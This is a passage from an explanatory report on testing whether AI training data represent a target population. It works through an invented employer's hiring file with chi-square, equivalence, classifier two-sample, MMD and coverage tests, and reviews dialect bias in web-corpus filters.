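Removing duplicates cut each group by 3%. The last stage removed 17% of the remaining women but 5% of the remaining men, perhaps because more women had taken time out to care for children. The person who wrote the rule may simply have wanted complete records. AESIA warns that data can become skewed in this way when records are less complete for some groups than for others.

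The table also shows that the employer can repair only part of the shortfall. Restoring the 1,080 records with gaps would raise the share of women to 41.2%, still below the 43% that a three-point margin requires. Recovering every lost record would raise it only to 41.7%. The remaining 4.3 points come from a difference between past applicants and the forecast, which changes to data cleaning cannot remove.

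The employer should do the same counts by age band and by whether applicants were invited or rejected. If managers had rejected nearly all the women whose records staff later deleted, the deletion would have raised women's apparent invitation rate and made the managers look fairer than they were.

Counting is easier when someone checks the data after each transfer. AESIA's guide gives the example of a developer who downloads data into a spreadsheet, loads them into a database and then extracts a selection for the AI system. AESIA recommends checking the content thoroughly at the source and then mainly checking that each transfer worked. For the promotion system, every employee must have a joining date and a current status. Only former employees should have a leaving date, and it must be later than the joining date. EASA similarly wants developers to be able to trace a dataset back to its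 source and reproduce every operation on it.

A file can pass all these checks and still be unrepresentative. AESIA's "representativeness ratio" would not reveal the problem either, because it divides the number of relevant attributes in a sample by its total number of attributes. A file with ten columns, eight of them relevant, would score 0.8 whether women made up 38% of it or 3%. A more useful measure here, which AESIA lists under completeness, divides the number of times a value occurs by the number expected. For women in the employer's file, that gives 3,800 ÷ 4,600, or 0.83.

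### Datasheets and data statements

A loss table covers only part of a dataset's history. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those manufacturers supply with electronic components. The datasheet's questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and how they will distribute and maintain it.

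Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote a question about whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether it represents that set and how the creators verified this. If it is not representative, the creators should explain why. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest also naming the target population and stating whether the dataset was meant to be a miniature of that population or to cover it. Creators would then report a measurement that fits that aim, along with any known limits.

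In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A data statement explains why the dataset's creators chose its texts and which variety of language the texts contain, since "English" could mean African American English or the English of Indian newspapers. It describes the writers or speakers, and the people who labelled the texts, by characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and native language. It also records when and where people produced the texts, and for what audience. If the employer wanted to train a model on covering letters, these details would help it judge whether the writers resembled its future applicants.

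Such documents are useful only if people complete them properly. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, has a similar kind of document called a dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed all 7,433 dataset cards on the platform. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or creators may document datasets more carefully when people already use them.

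The sections that matter most for finding bias are often the least complete. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards on the same platform. About two-thirds of the entries describing a dataset and its structure had at least partial content, compared with 17% of entries on how people created the dataset and 9% of entries on what to consider before using it. Practice may have improved since then. NIST, the US standards institute, included templates in its outline *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) because the people it consulted wanted to know exactly what to record.

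A completed datasheet can still contain unsupported claims. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found one from a conference that required documentation for every new dataset. It described its sample of Wikipedia passages as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information" without justifying the claim. Readers should therefore look for numbers and methods they can check.

### Data with no history

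A purchased or scraped dataset may come with no usable documentation. The first step is to ask the seller or creator the datasheet questions, and a buyer can make the answers a condition of the contract. For data from outside sources, EASA allows a developer to treat a later stage as the origin, such as the day a supplier delivered the files. The developer should still explain what happened to the data before then, so this option does not help if that history is unknown.

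The buyer can sometimes recover part of the history from the data itself. Dates show the period, web addresses show which sites dominate, and repeated passages show copying. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a dataset of European church buildings whose creators found that two-thirds of it came from Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Spain. The creators thought this probably reflected how active the local Wikipedia communities were rather than where Europe's churches are. These checks can expose a skew but can't rule one out, because deleted records leave no trace in the file.

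Stronger evidence comes from a fresh test set drawn from the target population, with a documented history and enough people in each group. AESIA warns that a system trained on a single source may do well on data from that source and much worse on data from another. If the employer bought a file of unknown origin, testing a model on part of that file would therefore prove little. The employer could instead train the model on the file and test it on recent applications that independent assessors had rated. A good result would support using the model for similar applicants, even though the file's origin remained unknown. Without such a test, the file is still presumed to be biased.

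## Comparing the dataset with population figures

The invented employer's specification sets a target of 46% women in the training data, within three percentage points. Women make up 38% of the employer's file of 10,000 past applications, which is clearly too low, but the employer needs a method that also works for smaller files and narrower gaps. Several common methods do not work in those cases, and some would pass even this file, despite its eight-point gap.

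### The chi-square test

A chi-square goodness-of-fit test compares the number of records in each category with the number expected if the file matched the target. For each category, the analyst squares the difference between the two numbers, divides by the expected number and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

Women contribute (3,800 − 4,600)² ÷ 4,600 = 139.1 and men contribute (6,200 − 5,400)² ÷ 5,400 = 118.5, so χ² is about 258. If the employer had drawn 10,000 people at random from a population with 46% women, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance cannot plausibly explain a value of 258.

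If the file held only 100 applications, 38 of them from women, the same calculation would give a χ² of 2.6. Random samples would show a gap at least this large about 11% of the time (p = 0.11), which is above the usual 5% limit, so the file would pass the test. The percentages have not changed, but χ² grows in proportion to the number of records. With an eight-point gap, any file of fewer than 150 records would pass simply because it is small.

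A non-significant result means only that the evidence against a match is weak. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) list reading such a result as "no difference" among the most widespread errors in scientific writing. The error also occurs in AI research. For *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), researchers created AI agents to represent the residents of two American counties and ran chi-square tests on ten characteristics to validate the agents against census data. In one county, p was 0.94 for age and 0.12 for language spoken at home, and the researchers treated both results as confirmation of a match. The agents may well match the residents, but these results cannot establish that they do.

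In large files, by contrast, the test can reject differences too small to matter. If women made up 45% of the employer's 10,000 applications, the file would be well within the three-point margin but would fail the test (p = 0.045). *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 100,000 bank customers. When the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%, a standard test rejects the match (p = 0.0015), although few bankers would care about the change. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* describes the same problem with 1.97 million rows of flight data. The chi-square test rejected even a variable that followed its target almost perfectly, so the researchers stopped using it to decide whether data were representative.

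### Measures of the size of the gap

One way round the problem is to measure how large the gap is, regardless of the number of records. Banks commonly use the population stability index to check whether current customers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. If *p* is a category's share of the file and *q* its target share, the index is

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

For the employer's file, the term for women is −0.08 × ln(0.38 ÷ 0.46) = 0.015 and the term for men is 0.08 × ln(0.62 ÷ 0.54) = 0.011, so the index is 0.026. By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The employer's file is well below the lower threshold. Women's share would have to fall to about 31% for the index to reach 0.1, and to about 23% for it to reach 0.25.

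Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis and call them arbitrary. They also found that the index can reach a threshold by chance in small samples. In simulations with 50 records in ten equal categories, it reached 0.25 in 24% of cases even though the population had not changed.

Other measures have their own customary thresholds, and these conflict. The table applies four of them to the employer's gap.

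| Measure | Value for 38% against 46% | Customary verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0.026 | No substantial change |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure | 0.013 | "Excellent" match |
| Cramér's V, the square root of χ² ÷ number of records | 0.16 | "Good" match |
| Weighted effect size proposed by du Pisanie and colleagues | 0.16 | Practically significant difference |

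With only two categories, the last two measures give the same value. The aviation researchers rate 0.16 as good, while du Pisanie and colleagues recommend treating anything above 0.1 as a difference that matters in practice. Someone who chose a measure after seeing the data could therefore reach either conclusion. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 measures of data quality for medical AI, 18 of them for comparing distributions, and urges users to record why they chose each measure and what threshold they applied.

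The employer can avoid most of this by stating the gap in percentage points, which managers and applicants can understand without a scale of adjectives. The employer still needs a different kind of test to account for chance.

### Equivalence tests

A chi-square test starts by assuming that the file matches the target and looks for evidence against this. An equivalence test, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, starts by assuming that the two differ by enough to matter. The employer must reject both the claim that the true share of women is 43% or less and the claim that it is 49% or more, each at the 5% level. If there is too little evidence to reject both, the file fails, as the presumption of bias requires.

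A confidence interval gives the same answer. For a share *p* in a file of *n* records, the 90% interval is approximately

p ± 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The file passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 43% and 49%. The level is 90% rather than 95% because there are two tests, one for each limit, and each has a 5% chance of error.

| Records | Women | 90% interval | Chi-square test | Equivalence test |
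|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 38% | 37.2% to 38.8% | Fails | Fails |
| 100 | 38% | 30.0% to 46.0% | Passes | Fails |
| 10,000 | 45% | 44.2% to 45.8% | Fails | Passes |
| 100 | 46% | 37.8% to 54.2% | Passes | Fails |

The two tests disagree in three of the four cases. Neither file with 38% women passes the equivalence test. The interval for the large file lies entirely outside the margin, so the employer knows that the file has too few women. The interval for the small file is so wide that it includes both acceptable and unacceptable shares, so the employer would need more records to tell whether the file has too few women.

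A file with exactly 46% women needs about 750 records to pass. A random sample from a population with 46% women will rarely contain exactly 46%, so it needs about 2,400 records for an 80% chance of passing. If the true share is 44.5%, halfway to the 43% limit, it needs about 6,800 for the same chance.

A test that starts by assuming a match can pass an unrepresentative dataset, even if it allows a tolerance. Potgieter and colleagues propose a statistic for banks that tolerates small departures, but they start by assuming that the dataset resembles the population. With a tolerance of three percentage points, their method would still pass the file of 100 applications with 38% women.

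The interval assumes that each record is an independent draw from a stable stream of applicants. If a recruitment fair produced hundreds of similar applications at once, the real uncertainty would be greater than the interval indicates. A dataset can also match the population on every recorded characteristic and still differ from it on an unrecorded one.

### Setting the margin

Statistical theory cannot determine whether the margin should be three points or ten. The article on *baymedr*, a software package for analysing medical trials, leaves the choice to experts in the field or to regulators. According to Tomek and colleagues, drug regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of the average drug levels they produce in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Nobody has set a comparable figure for training data. AESIA suggests only that differences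 between groups in a system's results should be within "a sufficiently small delta".

The employer therefore has to set and defend its own margin. Its statistician can calculate how many records a given margin requires, but people who understand the jobs and the consequences of a wrong rejection should decide how large a gap matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a rule for banks that lowers the tolerance as the possible loss from an inaccurate model grows. In hiring, much of that loss falls on applicants, so their representatives should have a say in the margin too.

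A developer can also measure how a gap affects the model. It could take a file with enough women and reliable labels, remove women's records at random to lower their share a few percentage points at a time, and retrain the model after each step. If the model starts to overlook more qualified women than the specification allows, the lower limit should be safely above the share at which this happens. If the model does no worse with 38% women than with 46%, the three-point margin is stricter than this use requires. The developer should run this trial on data other than the file it intends to test, because otherwise it could adjust the margin to suit that file.

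Researchers who compare health records with surveys have set margins less directly. *Comparing Prevalence Estimates From Population-Based Surveys to Inform Surveillance* used a margin of five percentage points, based on an earlier study of vaccination and advice from another health department, and also tested 2.5 and 7.5 points. Reporting results for several margins lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the choice, provided the researchers named their main margin in advance.

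Some margins depend on the precision of the data rather than the consequences of a gap. *Electronic Health Records for Population Health Management* set its margins in line with the reference survey's 95% interval for high blood pressure, which was 7 to 7.5 points wide. Under this approach, a less precise survey makes the test easier to pass. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) proposes choosing the smallest margin that gives the test a stated chance of success, which would again favor small files. For the share of women, with an 80% chance of passing, a file of 100 records would be allowed a margin of about 15 points and a file of 10,000 only 1.5.

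### Combinations of groups

A file can have the right shares of women and older people but almost no older women. For example, a second invented file of 10,000 applications could match the employer's targets for sex and age exactly and still have this gap.

| | Expected from the target population | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 50 | 3,200 | 4,500 |
| Women aged 50 or over | 1,400 | 100 |
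| Men under 50 | 3,800 | 2,500 |
| Men aged 50 or over | 1,600 | 2,900 |
| All women | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Everyone aged 50 or over | 3,000 | 3,000 |

This dataset would pass separate tests of sex and age, but it contains only 100 older women. A model trained on it might apply patterns learned from older men to them. AESIA warns that a system may be impartial on gender and on race separately but biased against a particular combination of the two.

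Averages can hide the same kind of problem in a system's results. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that must miss no more than one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system meets the requirement overall but fails it for people with dark skin.

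The employer should therefore test each combination that its specification lists. A margin in percentage points may be too loose for smaller groups. With a three-point margin, a large file would pass even if it contained nobody from a group that should make up 2% of it. A relative margin works better. With a margin of one fifth, the group's share would have to be between 1.6% and 2.4%, and a file with exactly 2% would need about 3,300 records to pass.

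If a group is missing from the dataset, the population stability index is infinite under the formula that du Pisanie and colleagues give. The version that Potgieter and colleagues give leaves out any category with no records, so a missing group adds nothing of its own to the total. An analyst who calculates the index with software should check which version the software uses.

### Many tests at once

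Testing more characteristics also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a file is a random sample from the target population and an analyst runs ten independent chi-square tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each of the ten a threshold of 0.5%. In most research this is a precaution, but here it makes an unrepresentative file more likely to pass. A file of 250 applications with 38% women has a *p*-value of 0.011, so it would fail at the 5% level but pass at 0.5%.

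With equivalence tests, the employer can require the file to pass every test at the ordinary 5% level without such a correction. If the file's true share of any group is outside the margin, the file can pass every test only if it passes that group's test by luck, which has at most about a 5% chance of happening.

Requiring a file to pass every test makes a representative file more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. To have an 80% chance overall, it needs about a 98% chance on each test. For a characteristic like sex, with a three-point margin, reaching 98% takes about 4,300 records instead of 2,400. A short list of characteristics reduces this problem, but the employer has to settle the list before testing. Otherwise, it could drop the characteristics whose tests the file failed.

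### Which population to compare with

The result also depends on which population the target comes from, and the employer could compare its file with at least three. The figure for residents is new and was invented for this example.

| Reference population | Women | Gap from the file's 38% | What the gap could reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 41.7% | 3.7 points | Records lost or deleted after people applied |
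| Workers in the same occupations | 46% | 8 points | Those losses, and who heard of the jobs and chose to apply |
| Working-age residents | 50% | 12 points | All of these, and who trained for or entered the occupations |

Past applicants are a good reference for finding faults in record-keeping, but if the employer plans to recruit more widely, they are a poor reference for a tool that will assess future applicants. Residents are a poor reference for a job that requires a rare qualification.

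American courts have faced the same choice in discrimination cases. In 1977, the U.S. Supreme Court approved comparing the teachers in a school district near St Louis with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market, but left the lower courts to decide which area that market covered. Black teachers made up 3.7% of the 405 teachers the district had hired over two years. In the surrounding area, 15.4% of teachers were Black if the city of St Louis was included and 5.7% if it was not. The gap from 15.4% is about 6.5 standard errors, far too large for chance, while the gap from 5.7% is only about 1.7.

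Justice Byron White, in a separate opinion published with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), wrote that the government arguably should have had to produce evidence about the people who applied, or at least a reason to think they resembled the area's teachers. Applicant figures are closer to the decisions an employer makes, but they leave out people whom the employer's reputation or advertising discouraged from applying. An employer could therefore make its record look better by discouraging a group.

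The result of a representativeness test can depend on the choice of reference population. Friedson, Humphreys and Cha (2026), in *Measuring representation in clinical trials*, tested whether participants in American cancer trials matched patients with the same cancer in national records, then repeated the tests with the reference share shifted by five percentage points. The result changed for 24% of trials on sex, 40% on ethnicity and 32% on race. Real reference populations can differ by this much. Women make up 47.1% of people with colorectal cancer but 39.2% of those whose cancer has spread, so a trial of a drug for advanced cases could match the patients it is meant for and still appear to have too few women when compared with all colorectal cancer patients.

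Reference data have errors too. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions on Equal Employment Opportunity Tabulation* describes the tabulation as the main outside benchmark for comparing an American employer's workforce with the available labour market. The tabulation breaks down occupations by sex, race and age, which helps when checking combinations of groups. But according to the Census Bureau's *About the Equal Employment Opportunity Tabulation*, last revised in June 2025, the most recent edition used survey answers from 2014 to 2018. An employer using it to recruit in 2027 would be relying on answers about a decade old.

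Survey figures also have a margin of error, which the test should include. Suppose the employer's file had 44.5% women and the labour survey's 46% had a margin of error of two points at 90% confidence. If the employer treated 46% as exact, the file would pass, with an interval from 43.7% to 45.3%. When the test includes the errors in both figures, the file's share of women could be anywhere from 3.7 points below the target to 0.7 above it, so the file fails. More applications would not solve this, because most of the uncertainty comes from the survey.

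### When nobody recorded group membership

An employer cannot compare ethnic groups if its application form had no question about ethnicity. Where the law allows it to handle such data, the employer can ask applicants, find their ethnicity in other records or estimate it.

Asking people is usually the most accurate method for those who answer, but they may not be typical. Suppose the invented file had no column for sex and the employer sent all 10,000 applicants a voluntary survey. If 55% of the women and 40% of the men replied, the employer would receive 2,090 replies from women and 2,480 from men, making women 45.7% of the replies, with a 90% interval from 44.5% to 46.9%. The file would pass the equivalence test, although its true share of women is 38%.

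The employer could not detect the mistake from the replies alone. Because 5,430 people did not answer, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 20.9% to 75.2%. The employer could narrow this range by taking a random sample of the people who did not reply and trying hard to reach them. In future, it can ask everyone when they apply and keep the answers where recruiters cannot see them.

The employer can avoid a new survey by linking the applications to another source, but that source has to cover the right people. Payroll records include only the applicants the employer hired. A public register covers more people, but matching by name and address may fail more often for those who have moved or changed their name, as many women do when they marry. The employer should report how many records it failed to match and check whether the unmatched applicants differ in occupation, age or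 other recorded details. It also has to make sure that both sources define the groups the same way.

If neither method is possible, an analyst can estimate group membership from names and addresses. A first name often indicates sex, though names such as Kelly do not. For ethnicity, American researchers often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

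P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. One in 1,000 members of group A lives in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with three in 1,000 members of group B. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for B, so the applicant has a one-third probability of belonging to A and a two-thirds probability of belonging to B. The formula assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in the area.

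In 2009, Marc Elliott and colleagues compared the method's estimates with what nearly two million members of an American health insurer had reported about themselves, and found a correlation of 0.76. Given one member of a group and one non-member, the method assigned the higher probability to the member about 93% of the time. Native American and multiracial people were still difficult to identify. These results come from insured Americans, and the method may be more or less accurate for an employer's applicants or in another country.

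Even modest error rates can distort a comparison. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of applicants, and an analyst's method correctly identifies 80% of its members but wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to it. The estimated share is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%. If the analyst knows both error rates, they can recover the true share:

(0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10

To measure those rates, the employer needs a sample of its own applicants who have stated their ethnicity.

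The method's errors also distort comparisons of decisions between groups. Suppose managers invited 21% of the minority and 27% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. Only 64% of the people the method assigns to the minority belong to it. If its mistakes are unrelated to the managers' decisions, the invitation rates calculated from its assignments are 23.2% and 26.9%. Their ratio is 0.86, so the decisions appear to pass the rule.

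However, errors in estimated ethnicity may well be related to recruiters' decisions. Recruiters who react to names are likely to treat people with distinctive minority names worst, and the method identifies those people most reliably. The estimated gap could then be larger than the true one, so an analyst cannot assume that these errors always make discrimination look smaller.

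## Testing many variables at once, and testing text

A file can match its target on sex and on age and still contain almost no older women, as in the employer's second invented file. Checking every pair of characteristics would catch that gap but could miss others. Suppose a target population divides evenly by sex, age group and type of post, so that a file of 10,000 should have 1,250 people in each of the eight combinations. Another invented file might look like this.

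| | Office posts | Technical posts |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Women aged 50 or over | 0 | 2,500 |
| Men under 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Men aged 50 or over | 2,500 | 0 |

Every pair of characteristics, such as "woman" and "office post", has the correct 2,500 people, yet half the full combinations are missing. The aviation method in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* would pass this file because it compares each variable with its target separately and leaves pairs to a companion method. Real gaps are rarely this neat, but they are hard to find by hand because twenty characteristics form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

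### Training a classifier to tell two samples apart

A classifier is a model that sorts records into categories. If a classifier can distinguish a dataset's records from those of a trusted reference sample, the two must differ somewhere. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out a test based on this idea. The employer could run it with individual records from a labour survey, but not with published totals.

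1. Take 2,500 applications and 2,500 survey records with the same columns, and mark each record with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set 1,000 aside.
3. Train a classifier on the other 4,000 to predict the source.
4. Count how many of the 1,000 held-out records it identifies correctly.
5. Compare the count with what guessing would achieve.

Guessing gets 500 of 1,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or 15.8. If the classifier gets 550 right, *z* = (550 − 500) ÷ 15.8, or about 3.2. Guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts, so the samples almost certainly differ.

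An accuracy of 55% can reflect a serious gap between the file and the survey, even though guessing would give 50%. The file is 38% women and the survey is 46%. A classifier that saw only sex could do no better than assign every man to the file and every woman to the survey, which would be right (62% + 46%) ÷ 2 = 54% of the time. That eight-point gap in the share of women fails the employer's specification.

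The second file has too few older women. Separate tests of sex and age do not detect this, but a classifier that considers the two together could reach 63% accuracy. A model that only adds up separate scores for sex and age would stay at 50%, so the test can find only the kinds of difference that its classifier can learn.

More flexible classifiers can learn more kinds of difference, but they need more training records, which leaves fewer for the test. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, a test at the 5% level detects the difference 94% of the time with 1,000 held-out records but only 26% of the time with 100. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small datasets because it has to hold some records back.

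Like a chi-square test, this test assumes the two samples match unless the data show otherwise, so a small file can pass for lack of evidence. The employer could instead require proof that the classifier's accuracy is below some limit. A limit of 51.5% corresponds to a gap of three percentage points between the samples' shares of women. If the two samples came from identical populations, the employer would need about 6,900 held-out records for the file to have an 80% chance of passing. Even if the file passes, a better classifier might tell the samples apart.

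### What gives the dataset away

Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking for the cause of a difference by examining the records the classifier identifies most confidently and the features it relies on most. The employer can also remove a column and repeat the test. If accuracy falls from 55% to 50% when the years-of-experience column is removed, that column probably explains the difference. Removing one column may change nothing if another contains the same information, as age and graduation year do, so the employer should also try removing related columns together.

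Some differences come from how the data was recorded, not from the people in it. If the survey rounds experience to whole years and the application form asks for months, a classifier could identify the source of nearly every record from the format alone. The employer should put both sources in the same format and run the test again. Other differences come from the reference sample. For example, a survey of employed people leaves out unemployed people, some of whom will apply in the future.

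A remaining difference is harmless if it is outside the specification and affects neither the labels nor the tool's predictions. The employer needs evidence that both conditions hold, because a column that looks irrelevant, such as postcode, may be a proxy for ethnicity. The employer also has to examine the labels separately, because the survey does not record whom it would have invited to interview.

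### Maximum mean discrepancy

Another test compares two samples without training a classifier. The analyst chooses a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two records are, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean k(file, file) + mean k(reference, reference) − 2 × mean k(file, reference)

If both samples come from the same population, records are on average as similar to those in the other sample as to those in their own, so the result is close to zero. For the second file, let *k* be 1 if two people share both sex and age group, and 0 otherwise. The mean of *k* is 0.3492 within the file, 0.2920 within the target population and 0.2868 between them. MMD² is 0.3492 + 0.2920 − 0.5736 = 0.0676, and MMD is 0.26.

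Some kernels miss differences between distributions. If *k* gave one point when two records shared a sex and another when they shared an age group, the MMD would be zero, because the file has the right share of each. Statisticians call a kernel "characteristic" if its MMD is zero only when two distributions are identical. The common Gaussian kernel, whose similarity score falls smoothly as the distance between records grows, has this property.

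An analyst also has to choose a distance scale, which determines how quickly the score falls as records get farther apart. According to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), analysts usually set it to the median distance between records. That scale can be too coarse to detect a difference confined to a small group.

In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, MMD and a neural-network classifier were about equally good at distinguishing positive from negative facial expressions. The classifier was slightly better at distinguishing conference papers on neuroscience from those on Bayesian methods, succeeding in every trial while MMD succeeded in 95%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also point out that MMD values are in units that are hard to interpret, and the values do not show which variables differ.

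It is hard to set an acceptance margin for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), because few people could say whether an MMD of 0.05 matters. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* provides equivalence tests based on MMD. When the margin is small, the test that uses a normal approximation can pass too many datasets that differ by more than the margin. A test that uses repeated resampling controls this error better but is less likely to pass a dataset that falls within the margin.

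### Coverage tests

A dataset can match the population closely and still have too few examples of a rare case. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes a method for finding combinations of characteristics with fewer records than a threshold, and cites a rule of thumb of about 30. Suppose 12 of the 100 older women in the second file applied for technical posts. With a threshold of 30, there are enough records for older women as a whole, but not for those who applied for technical posts. Any narrower group within those 12, such as women who have also worked part-time, must also have too few records, so the method lists only the broadest groups that fall below the threshold.

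The search can still be enormous. If each of 20 yes-or-no characteristics can be "yes", "no" or unspecified, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Asudeh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always list the gaps quickly, because the list can be exponentially long, but real datasets often have far fewer gaps than the worst case. They also show how to choose a small set of extra records to collect, since one new record can help fill several gaps. Someone who knows the subject has to choose the characteristics and rule out unrealistic combinations, such as teenagers with graduate degrees.

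Asudeh and colleagues tried this on criminal records used to predict reoffending. A model that performed acceptably on a random test set could perform badly for minority groups, and filling the gaps improved its results for them. But 30 records are too few to measure a tool's error rate in a group, because the margin of error could be as large as 18 percentage points. Coverage counts also can't detect wrong labels or characteristics that nobody recorded.

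Photographs and free text do not come with ready-made categories. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, a guide to the DataEval software package, describes giving each image an embedding, as is done for words, and looking for images with few close neighbours. One method flags images with too few neighbours within a fixed radius. Another flags a chosen percentage of the most isolated images, so it reports gaps in any dataset, however good.

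Neither method can flag a kind of image that is entirely absent. In DataEval's example, a set of vehicle photographs appears to cover cities, suburbs and the countryside well, but all were taken in daylight. The guide suggests also measuring how many of the embedding's dimensions the images use. A low score would indicate a lack of variety, but someone would still have to work out that night-time images were missing. The embedding model may also be biased, placing members of some groups closer together or further apart than they should be.

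### Choosing a reference for text

No census of writing exists, so the developer of a language model has to decide what the model's corpus, or collection of text, should represent. The developer could include each language and dialect in proportion to its number of speakers, but some widely spoken dialects have little written material. Weighting texts by how many people read them would favour popular sites. The requests expected from users are the most direct guide to what the system must handle, but a log of past requests leaves out people who gave up because the system served them badly.

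If the invented employer uses a language model to score covering letters, future applicants' letters are the natural reference. A classifier could easily tell them from general web pages, so the employer would learn little from the two-sample test. Most of the 60 measures that Becker and colleagues collected are for tables, images and time series rather than text. Audits of text therefore mostly count websites, dates, languages, dialects, copies, and what filters keep and discard.

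### Early audits of a web corpus and a quality filter

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus of 365 million English documents from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google's patent search supplied more text than any other website, and up to about a tenth of the patents may have been machine translations. Among sampled pages, an estimated 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, and 51% were hosted in the United States. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is a rough guide to where pages come from, since many sites use data centres abroad. C4's largest sources also overlapped little with the most visited websites, so the corpus did not match what people read.

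C4's creators removed every document containing a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus before and after this step, using a classifier to estimate each document's dialect.

| Estimated dialect | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% of the removed documents they sampled fell into largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. None of this would be visible in the finished corpus, so they advise developers to document what is excluded.

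They also looked for copies of test material, because a model that was trained on the answers will appear better than it is. In the text-generation test sets they checked, between 2% and 25% of the reference answers appeared in C4.

Other developers choose text with a trained classifier. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was trained to distinguish reference texts, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages, and it favoured pages that resembled the reference texts. The two-sample test uses the same kind of classifier, but OpenAI used it to choose which pages to discard. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from its published description and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers.

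In a comparison of 968 schools, the average quality score was about one percentage point higher where the urban share of the county's population was 14 points higher, where the share of graduates among local adults was 17 points higher, or where local home values were twice as high. Each effect is modest, and school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation. But the effects add up to a large difference between rich, urban, educated areas and poor, rural, less educated ones.

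Gururangan and colleagues found no detectable difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. A developer might have accepted the preference for some articles if those articles were more accurate. In essays from an English-language exam, the assigned topic predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did.

### Audits since 2025

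Recent audits cover more languages and much larger corpora, and they show that newer filters are still biased against dialects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 open corpora and found little African American English in any of them. It made up 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. Of the 16 automated filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English.

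Deas and colleagues estimated the share of African American English with the same classifier that Dodge and colleagues used, and it makes many mistakes. Three speakers of the dialect checked a sample of the C4 documents that the classifier had labeled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts labeled with the least confidence, and in only 23% of those labeled with the most. Some were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The removal rates for C4 therefore describe text that the classifier labeled as African American English, much of which may be something else.

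The reviewers thought 51% of the C4 texts that contained features of the dialect were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Adding text that the classifier selects could therefore raise the dialect's measured share while giving a model more imitations to learn from.

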